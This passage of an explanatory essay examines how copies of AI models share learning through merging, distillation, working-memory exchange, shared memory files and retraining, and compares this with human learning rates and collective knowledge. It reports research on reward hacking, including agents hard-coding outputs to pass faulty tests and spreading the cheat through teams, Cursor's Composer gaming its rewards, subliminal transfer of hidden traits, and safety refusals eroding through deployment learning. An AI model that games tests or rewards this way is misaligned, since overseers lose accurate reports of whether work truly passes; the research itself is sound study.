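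Merging can still work well with a few specialists. *Orthogonal Model Merging* (2026) reports tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. A math specialist scored 19.0 on a math test, and a code specialist scored 38.5 on a coding test. A model merged from the two scored 23.6 and 43.7, so each skill seems to have helped the other. With a science specialist added, the merged model's math score rose to 25.0, but its coding score fell to 36.5. It scored 17.9 in science, below the specialist's 26.8.

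Other experiments have measured this decline with more tasks and models. *DivMerge* (2025) tested every combination of two to seven tasks and found that performance fell as tasks were added, though it fell least with the paper's own method. In preliminary experiments, *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) found that the best methods stopped improving after at most six models. The paper argues that each new specialist adds less to the range of weights that the merged model can reach. In *Merging Models on the Fly Without Retraining* (2025), a large image model lost 17.5% of its accuracy after absorbing 20 tasks in sequence, while two smaller versions lost 21.3% and 24.1%. *MergeBench* (2025) also found that larger language models keep more of their specialists' performance, probably because they have more room for separate skills.

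When models are merged, accuracy on some tasks can fall far more than the average. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) took eight base models, trained a specialist from each one for each of eight language tasks, and merged the eight specialists that shared a base model. Plain averaging reduced the specialists' accuracy by an average of 14% to 29%, depending on the base model. For the largest base model, with 14 billion weights, accuracy at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative fell only from 97.1% to 95.1%. Accuracy at working out what a pronoun refers to fell from 84.5% to 12.7%, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. The researchers also merged 25 random groups of eight specialists from a public collection. In two-thirds of the groups, performance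 on at least one task fell by more than 30%, and only one group stayed within 10% of the specialists' performance on every task.

Cao and colleagues found that merges were more likely to fail the more differently the specialist models represented the same input inside the network. Conflicting weight changes, the usual explanation, hardly predicted which merges would fail, and the choice of merging method made little difference. If one specialist represents a scan internally as 0 and another as 10, any single value in a merged model is at least 5 away from one of them. That is a squared error of at least 25, a quarter of the squared distance between the two. According to the researchers' theorem, this minimum error can rise toward half the squared distance when many specialists disagree in many directions. If that is right, a better formula for combining weights won't preserve skills that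 need incompatible representations.

This also helps explain why eight DiLoCo copies lost about 1% while eight specialists often lost 20%, although the two percentages are different measures. DiLoCo's copies learn the same task and return to a shared version after a few dozen steps, so their representations have little time to diverge. The specialists learn different tasks and are combined only at the end.

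### Why networks with different starting points can't be averaged

All of these methods start from a common base. Two networks trained from different random starting weights may be equally good and still produce nonsense when their weights are averaged, as a small example shows.

A network receives the thickness of a heart wall and the strength of the heart's electrical signal. It has two hidden units, which are the values it computes between input and output. In network A, the first unit copies the thickness and the second copies the signal. The output multiplies the first unit by 1 and the second by −1:

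output of A = thickness − signal

Network B has learned the same rule with its hidden units in the opposite order. Its first unit copies the signal and its second copies the thickness, and its output weights are −1 and 1. For a patient with a thickness of 3 and a signal of 1, both networks give 2.

Averaging the input weights makes both hidden units compute half the thickness plus half the signal, which is 2 for this patient. Averaging the output weights gives (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0 and (−1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0. The merged network computes:

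0 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 0

It gives 0 for every other patient too. Two networks that agreed completely have produced one that knows nothing.

Here an engineer could swap B's units and then average without any loss. This is much harder in a real network. A single layer of 1,000 units has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders, and two networks with different starting points usually haven't learned the same units anyway. One may use three units for what the other does with one. Specialists trained from a common base avoid the problem because they inherit the same order, and further training rarely changes the weights enough for two units to trade places. Cao and colleagues note that networks with weights on a straight line between those of such specialists often work well too, which is why averaging can succeed.

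### Distillation

Distillation avoids the problem of order, because the student can arrange its own weights in any way that gives the teacher's answers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared two forms of distillation. With hard labels, the student trains on text the teacher wrote. With soft labels, it also gets the probabilities the teacher assigned to the alternatives. In the paper's soft-label version, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position.

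Soft labels carry more information than hard labels. Tang and colleagues used models that choose from 50,304 words and word fragments, so a hard label conveys at most about 16 bits, while a soft label is a list of 50,304 probabilities. The students needed fewer training steps with soft labels and learned more consistently. A few hundred different texts, each used many times, gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts.

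Companies commonly use soft labels to train small models from large ones. This requires knowing which entry in the teacher's list corresponds to which word, so when the teacher's and student's vocabularies differed, Tang and colleagues used only the entries that matched. Hard labels don't have this limitation, since any model that can process text can train on them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

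In 2025, Cloud and others reported that a student can also pick up things nobody meant to teach it, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and train a second copy of the original model on the rest, without the instruction about owls. This copy often names the owl when asked for its favorite animal.

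Cloud and others explained this by the shared starting point. Changing a network so that it favors owls also slightly changes which numbers it produces, because the same weights affect both. A student with the same original weights can match those numbers by moving its weights in a similar direction, which also makes it favor owls. In a network that arranged its weights differently, matching the numbers has no particular connection with owls. This account fits an experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which tried to pass on preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated model families. After training with an OLMo teacher, the Qwen student named tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4%. With a Qwen teacher and an OLMo student, the rate fell from 11.3% to 6.2%, and no preference clearly transferred.

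Tang and colleagues then separated two things that models can share, their starting weights and the order of their training data. They used small models with 160 million weights, whose makers had trained several versions that differed in one or both. The researchers counted a student as successful if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every student in a comparison group whose teacher had no preference.

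| What the teacher and student shared | Successful students | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared start makes a large difference, but it isn't necessary. Even students with a completely different design succeeded in 14% of runs, with a median gain of 2.5 points. These medians exclude failed students, so they overstate transfer between unrelated models in a typical run.

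Some of the transfer may be simpler than the name suggests. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in one model family, but only 5% to 36% in another. Feng and colleagues report that where preferences have passed between unrelated models through ordinary text, readers could often find traces of the preference in the text, where unrelated models can use them too.

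Researchers have also disagreed about whether subliminal learning is a quirk of one training method. Many experiments use an adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the original weights unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect was also fragile, with one student naming the wolf 50.4% of the time when its test began with the same standard instruction as its training, but only 12.9% of the time without it.

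Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with the best step size for each adapter, and the peak at medium sizes disappeared. Students with the smallest adapters now picked up the teacher's preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its weights. Given far more data, however, fully trained students picked up the preference too. The researchers suggest that a student with little freedom to change can't fit each list separately, so it finds a simple change that improves its guesses on all of them, such as adopting the teacher's preference. The effect therefore looks like a general result of how networks learn, though its strength depends on the training method.

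Real skills can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher to count letters in words until it was right 97.6% of the time. A student from the same base model then trained on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. It counted letters better than a comparison student, which scored 26.6%, but still far worse than the teacher. A student from a different base scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its own comparison student, so it gained almost nothing. This is a poor way to share a skill, even between copies. The result matters more as a warning that two models from the same base can exchange traits through data that look harmless.

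### Exchanging working memory instead of text

Merging and distillation change a network's weights. Running instances can also share what they have just worked out by sending their working memory, called the cache. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that two copies of the same model can use each other's caches directly, while different models generally need some translation.

A cache is very large compared with the text behind it. In *Think Before You Speak* (2026), researchers moved caches between two models from the Qwen3 family, one with 8 billion weights and one with 4 billion. Both have 36 layers, and each layer saves 8 index lists and 8 content lists of 128 numbers for every word or word fragment:

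36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 73,728 numbers

At 16 bits each, that is about 1.2 million bits, while fewer than 20 would be enough to identify the word. But as with weight updates, the cache's size overstates how much information it holds, because a second copy of the same model could rebuild it from the words. Sending the cache to that copy mostly saves reading time. The two Qwen3 models have different weights, so the receiver gets something it wouldn't have computed itself. Their caches fit together only because their dimensions happen to match, which isn't true of most pairs of models.

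*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) dealt with this by training a small extra network to translate one model's cache for another. The receiver was 3.1% to 5.4% more accurate than when the models exchanged text, and it answered about 2.5 times faster because neither model had to write a message word by word. However, *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) points out that this method matches the caches position by position, so both models have to read the same input. The sender can share its interpretation of that input but can't pass on content the receiver hasn't read. *Latent Cache Flow* instead compresses the sender's whole cache into a fixed-size summary that a model with a different input can use.

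The evidence that caches work better than words is mixed. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which a trained channel of this kind matched text but never beat it. It also cites an audit which found that a team's accuracy isn't enough to determine whether the hidden messages contributed anything. A receiver might do better because the added numbers changed how it processed the question, even if it learned nothing from the sender. The paper also notes that deployed systems that combine several language models all exchange text, since text is the only format every model can use. Agents' shared memory files also depend on every model being able to use text.

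### Losing old skills

Any channel that changes the receiver's weights can damage what the receiver already knew, which researchers call forgetting. The two hospitals, for example, had settled on a weight of 1.75, which left the first hospital with an error of about 0.28. If the network then trains only on the second hospital's scans, the weight moves to 2 and the first hospital's error rises to 0.5. The damage can't be seen in the new training data. Forgetting and interference in merging both happen because one weight has to serve two purposes.

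The usual protection is replay, which mixes some of the old data into the new. If the first hospital's scans make up a fifth of the new training data, the weight settles at about 1.92 and the error on those scans rises only to 0.43. Lidin and colleagues did much the same with their 72-billion-weight model, making ordinary web text about 25% of the data in the last phase of basic training and 20% in the final stage of conversation training. Some simpler skills still declined slightly during the last phase of basic training, while more complex ones improved. These results don't show how much larger the declines would have been without the old text.

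Distillation can also cause forgetting. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, students that trained longer on lists of numbers often picked up more of the teacher's preference but became worse at ordinary language. Students whose teacher had no preference declined in the same way, so the damage came from training on numbers, not from the preference.

Adapters are another way to limit forgetting. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work by Biderman and others, who found that models with adapters forgot less than fully trained models but often learned new tasks less well. The newer results show another drawback, which is that small adapters make hidden preferences pass more easily. With any method, engineers can keep the old file and restore it if the new training does too much damage, whereas a doctor who learns a bad habit can't return to an earlier state this way.

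### How much two models need to have in common

The channels differ mainly in how closely related the two models must be. Averaging gradients at every step requires identical weights. DiLoCo lets copies train separately for dozens or hundreds of steps, as long as they regularly return to a shared version. Merging needs only a common base model, but it becomes unreliable once the models have learned several different tasks. Direct cache exchange works best between copies, and different models usually need a trained translator. Only text and distillation work well between models with nothing in common, though distillation with soft labels needs a way to match their vocabularies.

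Hinton's claim that copies can share trillions of bits therefore applies within a family of closely related models, but not automatically from one generation to the next. If a company trains a new model from random weights, it can't add in the weight changes that its old model accumulated. The new model has to learn everything again, either from the saved data or from the old model.

Specialization also makes it harder for copies to share what they learn. If they keep averaging their weights while doing different jobs, they might blur skills that need different representations. Letting them specialize freely would avoid this, but they would then have to teach each other much of what they learn, although an AI teacher can correct every word of a student's work for thousands of students at once.

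## What copied AI systems share in actual use

Brown reported Hinton's claim that whenever one copy learns something, all the others know it. This normally stops being true once a developer releases a model. Suppose a cardiologist tells a hospital's AI assistant that one scanner makes heart walls look two millimeters too thick. The assistant can allow for this for the rest of the conversation, but an instance that a colleague starts five minutes later won't have this information.

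### Fixed weights

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. They may collect feedback and train a better version on it, but in separate rounds. The news about the scanner can therefore reach other instances only if somebody writes it down where they will look, or it ends up in a later version's training data. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares a released model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he can't form new memories.

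Freezing the weights has advantages. Further training can damage old skills, and a model's safety training is stored in the same weights. In the Oxford example, a coding assistant that learns from its conversations refuses risky requests, and users object, often with good reason. After thousands of these exchanges, the assistant refuses less often, although nobody attacked it, and the results of its earlier safety tests no longer describe its behavior. Notes are also easier to correct than weights. If the cardiologist was wrong about the scanner, the hospital can delete the note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a single lesson from a network.

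### Notes, skill libraries and frequent retraining

Developers have mostly used text to work around the problem. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that ChatGPT keeps details about its users and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, takes notes on their preferences and feedback. These notes help the instances that later serve the same user. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes files that several agents can share. A company might have one file that all its agents can read but not change, and a separate file for each user that the agents can also edit. A log records which agent added each memory, and in which session, so that developers can trace a bad memory and undo it.

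In May 2026 Anthropic added a process called dreaming, which is still a preview that developers have to request. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), dreaming reviews past sessions on a schedule, looks for patterns that no single agent could see, such as a mistake that many agents make, and rewrites the shared memory based on what it finds.

A skill library stores procedures that have worked, usually as computer code. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematics problems. The agents had a public board for findings, private messages, and a library that stored the source file of every successful proof.

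Customers report large gains from such products. Anthropic quotes the internet company Rakuten, whose agents made 97% fewer errors on the first attempt, and the document-checking company Wisedocs, which sped up its checks by 30%. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, found that its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming. These figures come from product announcements that describe neither the tasks nor the baselines, so they are weak evidence of how large the gains are. A 97% drop is believable if the agents had been repeating the same few mistakes. The figures also don't show how much of the gain comes from agents remembering their own work and how much from reading what others have learned. Rakuten's memory stays within its own workspace, so it doesn't help other companies' agents, even though they may be copies of the same model.

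The programming-tool company Cursor comes closer to what Hinton described. It retrains its coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of words and word fragments from conversations with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it. A full cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a model that suggests the next piece of code. The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

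A lesson from use can reach every copy of a model within hours, but only as part of an average over a huge number of conversations. The copies will therefore pick up a habit that thousands of users reward, but probably not one cardiologist's remark about one scanner.

Bad lessons spread in the same way. Composer's training at first discarded every example with an incorrect tool call, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to avoid penalties for bad code by asking the user a question instead of writing code. The engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards.

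### How much shared memory helps

*Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* measured what agents gain from reading each other's records. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents answered questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles. They shared their successful attempts and the rules they had drawn from them. After 50 questions each, the success rate was 0.62. A single agent needed 500 questions to reach the same rate:

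10 agents × 50 questions = 500 questions

Sharing made the team learn ten times as fast, but the agents didn't learn more from each question. Gradient averaging works the same way. The team's figure is a best case for sharing, because it comes from the agent that went last in each round and could read everything the others had just stored.

A shared store helps only if agents use it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested pairs of agents whose tasks depended on each other. Pairs running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials when they shared a store and in none when each agent had a private one, although they wrote just as often. In a second team's version of the experiment, pairs succeeded in 47 trials with a shared store and in none with private ones. With Claude Sonnet 5, however, most agents had a partner that never wrote anything, and at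 most one pair in 50 succeeded. Even GPT-6 Astra agents wrote to the store in only about half of the trials when the researchers left one sentence out of the prompt.

A shared memory store can do harm even when every agent uses it. *CoMem* (2026) compared several memory designs on teams of agents, with tasks that included ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and a set of formal planning puzzles. MacNet and DyLAN are two ways of organizing a team.

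| Task and team | Memory design | Success without memory | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores, MacNet | CoMem | 79.85% | 89.55% |
| Planning puzzles, MacNet | CoMem | 60.78% | 70.19% |
| Planning puzzles, DyLAN | G-Memory | 67.78% | 59.53% |
| Planning puzzles, DyLAN | MetaGPT | 67.78% | 52.80% |

The winning design is the paper's own, so its margin may be overstated. The older designs' losses are more informative. The paper attributes them to agents recording every unchecked attempt, until the useful records are hard to find among the failures.

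Sharing selectively seems to be the remedy. *Learning to Share* (2026) trained a system to decide which intermediate results parallel teams should pass on. On GAIA, a test of everyday research tasks, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points for teams running the mid-sized model Qwen3-32B, but by only 1.2 points for teams running the stronger GPT-5.1. Tasks took 8.4 minutes less on average. However, *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that strict selection can leave agents with no guidance at all.

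That paper also shows when adding contributors stops helping. Its agents did tasks on websites for different users, and some could read records from other users' agents. This raised their success by 4.10 points when the stored experience covered few of the tasks. As coverage grew, the gain fell to 1.30 points and then to −0.13, presumably because each agent's own records had become good enough. When the researchers replaced correct demonstrations with records of what agents had actually done, success fell by 1.53 points for the agents that didn't share and by 5.90 for those that did, because sharing exposed them to everyone's mistakes.

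### Ten thousand agents on one problem

These teams were all small, but in September 2026 OpenAI used copying on a far larger scale to settle a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

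OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI started groups of agents, all running an unreleased model, on several open problems and gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes question. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems and added this solution to their prompts. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started.

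The agents exchanged text, and those in the same group could send each other messages. To share ideas between groups, OpenAI's programming tool Codex collected the most useful ones and OpenAI included them in new prompts. The account describes no exchange of weight changes or working memory among the agents. OpenAI did change the weights once, when it switched the agents to a version of the model that had trained for longer. This made every agent more capable at once, which no human research team can do, but OpenAI doesn't attribute the improvement to anything the agents had learned about fluids.

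They sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes and wrote about 130 billion tokens, meaning words and word fragments:

130 billion tokens ÷ 2.7 million messages ≈ 48,000 tokens per message

The agents wrote about a short book's worth of text for every message they sent. If the successful group sent all the messages, each of its agents sent about 270, or three an hour. The agents mostly worked alone and told each other little of what they had tried. At two bytes per token, everything they wrote would fill 260 gigabytes, an eighth of the size of a model with a trillion weights.

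The agents also depended on what people had written. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on a technique by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a breakdown out of an infinite series of well-behaved layers. The agents found a way to keep the outside force smooth, which the two mathematicians had not managed to do.

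A less visible kind of sharing may have played a part. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, partly using OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work. In its announcement, it said that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but did not rule this out. When user data is used to improve models, something a user tells one instance can slowly reach all of them, and both the user and the developer may be unable to trace it.

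OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck put the cost of the computing at several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the list price of GPT-6 Astra, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a smaller team, so it is unknown whether the work needed 10,000 agents. Copying clearly made it possible to staff the project without training each agent in mathematics separately. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in about 100 years of work in under four days.

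### Mistakes that copies share

OpenAI encouraged its groups to try different approaches, which made thousands of identical agents less likely to get stuck in the same place. Using another company's model might not add much variety. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel counts fewer than five prominent AI minds and considers them very similar because they trained on roughly the same data. Patel doesn't measure the similarity, but later experiments on cheating showed several companies' models failing in the same way.

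Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test and told them not to cheat. For example, a test might require an addition program to return 5 for 2 + 2, so correct code would fail. An agent could accept the failure, report the fault, or cheat by adding a line that returns 5 in just this case.

When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and gave them a file showing each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents' weights never changed, so the effect came from what they read.

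The label on an example strongly affected whether agents copied it. In one experiment, agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, but only 68% of the time when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. A single sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat without any example. Vaid concludes that agents take acceptance as permission. But the example also taught them a method, since most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected.

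An AI reviewer didn't stop the cheat from spreading. The reviewer was a copy of the same model as the workers, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a copy assigned to review can catch what other copies do wrong. But 34% of the workers who then saw the cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents where each agent saw unlabeled code from six neighbors. One agent was a planted cheater. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% among the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12%. In the smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat.

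The same weakness appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in small open models from Meta and Alibaba. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A mixed team might therefore resist better than a team of copies, but one company's models are not a reliable safeguard, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

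These experiments probably overstate the danger in one respect, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task had a test that honest code could not pass. The habit also spread only weakly through notes. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Still, DeepMind's 100 mathematics agents also produced cheats, even though their prompt forbade cheating. Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep most cheats from being marked as accepted.

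### If copies learned on the job

In June 2025, when few products had any shared memory, Patel (2025) argued that pooled learning would transform AI once models could learn as they work. In Patel's view, people are useful mainly because they pick up context and improve with practice, whereas a language model improves during a session and then loses what it learned. Written notes can't make up for this, just as a series of beginners couldn't learn the saxophone by each trying once and leaving instructions for the next. If models did learn from experience, copies in every kind of workplace could combine what they had learned, so that "one AI is basically learning how to do every single job in the world". Patel thought such a system might become superintelligent without further advances in its algorithms, and gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn office work as well as a person does.

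Several replies questioned how hard the problem is. One writer of *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that ordinary training on feedback could already work much as human learning does. Models need more examples than people and are worse at judging their own work, but Greenblatt saw both as differences of degree. Greenblatt added that if learning from few examples takes a lot of computing, the jump would be slower than Patel expected. In the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert called the challenge "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", which better handling of notes and documents could solve by about 2027.

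Events have partly supported Lambert. The Navier–Stokes agents passed notes and solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for some 90 years. But mathematics suits this method unusually well, because a proof is a text and a computer can check it. Patel had already made an exception for programming for much the same reason. The saxophone argument is about skills that nobody can write down, such as the cardiologist's ability to spot a suspicious scan, so a proof about fluids doesn't test it.

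Learning through weights has advanced less. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) observed that AI companies were still paying suppliers to build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser, which would be pointless if they were close to a model that learns as people do. Transformer reports that Anthropic's Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026. Google's Titans design has a small memory module that changes its own weights in response to unexpected input, while the main network stays frozen. HOPE, a related Google model with layers that learn at different speeds, has at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, thinks HOPE forgets only a little less. In *8 Predictions*, written after Anthropic released its Mythos model in June 2026, Patel still treats continual learning as a future development and describes AI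 as having to write text files to carry information from one session to the next.

Patel accepts that pooling what many copies learn would be harder than updating one user's copy. If every hospital's copy learned on its own, somebody would have to merge thousands of models that had changed in different ways, and merging even eight specialist models often ruins some of their skills. Cursor avoids merging by collecting its users' conversations and training a single model on them, but its customers have to let it use their data. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts for that permission, or to keep their best models from anyone who refuses.

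Pooling may also add less as the number of copies grows. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel suggests that the benefit could follow a power law in the number of copies at work. Suppose each tenfold increase removes a fifth of the remaining mistakes. Going from 1 copy to 10 cuts 100 mistakes to 80. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts 51 to 41, so the 9,000 extra copies remove half as many mistakes as the first nine extra copies did. Someone replying on the site objects that some jobs are full of rare cases, and that even the billionth copy of a researcher would see important things the others had missed.

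Pooling, on the other hand, costs less than giving each user a separate model. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory at every step, whether it is writing one answer or thousands. Patel estimates that a large model runs efficiently only when it is producing more than 2,400 texts at once, and that a person with a private set of weights might pay over 100 times as much for the same work. A big hospital group could perhaps afford its own version, but most individual doctors would have to use the shared one, along with whatever it had learned from everybody else. Patel warns that what it had learned could include a hidden instruction planted by some user.

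## Whether language and shared databases let people keep up

People pooled what they learned long before AI companies did, through speech, writing, schools and libraries. Together, the members of a society can know far more than any one of them. But each person still has to take knowledge in through the eyes and ears, and researchers have measured how fast people can do this.

### Speech, reading and thought in bits per second

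The figure of about 39 bits a second for speech comes from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019). The researchers recorded 170 people reading 15 texts aloud, with the same content in each of 17 languages, and counted their syllables. From large collections of writing, they also estimated how hard each syllable is to guess from the one before it in the same word. As CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains, a syllable carries 5 bits if guessing it is like picking one of 32 options, and 8 bits if there are 256. Then:

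information per second = bits per syllable × syllables per second

A Basque syllable carries 4.8 bits and a Vietnamese one 8.0. To convey 39 bits a second, a Basque speaker would need about 8.1 syllables a second and a Vietnamese speaker about 4.9. People tend to speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information, so languages differ less in bits per second than in syllables per second. Coupé and colleagues suggest that the human brain limits this rate. If so, a better-designed language wouldn't help people share knowledge much faster.

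Reading is somewhat quicker. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At that speed, the 100,000-word cardiology textbook takes seven hours, compared with about 11 hours aloud. Brysbaert also found that people read about as fast as the fastest speech they can follow, which suggests that understanding the words limits reading speed more than moving the eyes does.

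Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the rate for human behavior as a whole at about 10 bits a second. Their first example is a typist who manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit for someone who has read the text before it:

2 words per second × 5 letters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

The same method gives 13 bits a second for a talk at 160 words a minute, a third of the figure from Coupé and colleagues. Their figure is higher because they used only the previous syllable to predict the next one, while Zheng and Meister assume a listener who uses everything said so far and so can guess much of what comes next.

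They collected rates for other activities too:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing a string of 0s and 1s | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Following a talk in English | 13 |
| Memorizing the order of a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |

The figure of 10 bits a second is a rough order of magnitude. The Rubik's cube is the most useful example because it separates perception from movement. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements. One record holder took 5.5 seconds to take in the arrangement and about 7 more to solve the cube blindfolded, and faster fingers would hardly have shortened the first step. By comparison, the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

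*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. Hitting a key harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing to the estimate. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that this leaves out the unconscious signals people use to walk or recover from a stumble. He and a colleague argue in a published comment that such control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system, according to the summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). But for conscious tasks, Sauerbrei called the case for a low rate "pretty airtight".

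The objection matters for skills like reading heart scans. At 10 bits a second and 16 waking hours a day, the cardiologist's five years in the clinic would have given her about 130 megabytes, less than a four-hundredth of the size of the 61.1-gigabyte model. But she may have learned a good deal from the scans without noticing. Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning adds little, and they give the example of kittens that experimenters raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to seeing lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180:

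log₂(180 ÷ 40) ≈ 2 bits

This is convincing for a general feature of the visual world, which is the same wherever the kitten looks, but less so for recognizing a particular heart disease, which may require learning many separate distinctions.

### Societies as collective brains

No one person has to learn everything a society knows. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, compare people to neurons in a larger brain. In their account, new tools and methods come mostly from lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of old ideas, which spread because people choose whom to copy. A method can spread and improve without anyone understanding why it works. People who lose access to this shared knowledge do badly, however intelligent they are. As evidence, Muthukrishna and Henrich cite explorers who died in places where the locals lived comfortably.

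The rate of innovation then depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they pass things on and how much they differ from one another. AI copies are well ahead in contact and accuracy, but people differ more from one another, at least compared with copies of a single model.

That advantage matters more than it may seem, because too much contact can do harm. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues explain in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022) that members of a small, tightly connected group tend to conform, so the group has fewer ideas to combine. The AI agents in Vaid's networks did something similar when they copied a neighbor's cheating. A large country usually has too little contact between its members and would gain from more.

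Variety also has a cost, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues show with a simple model. Each person has a fixed capacity, b, to spend on learning M fields:

skill of a specialist in one field = b

skill of a generalist in each field = b ÷ M

Suppose each person has ten years to study and medicine has ten fields. A specialist spends all ten years on one field, while a generalist spends a year on each. A team of specialists knows far more than a team of generalists, but its members have trouble working together because they have little knowledge in common. Larger populations can support more specialization. A small town may have one doctor for everything, while a doctor in New York can treat a single part of the kidney because others cover the rest of the body. A language model faces less of this trade-off, since it can learn every field in one training run and each copy then has that knowledge.

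### Knowing who knows what

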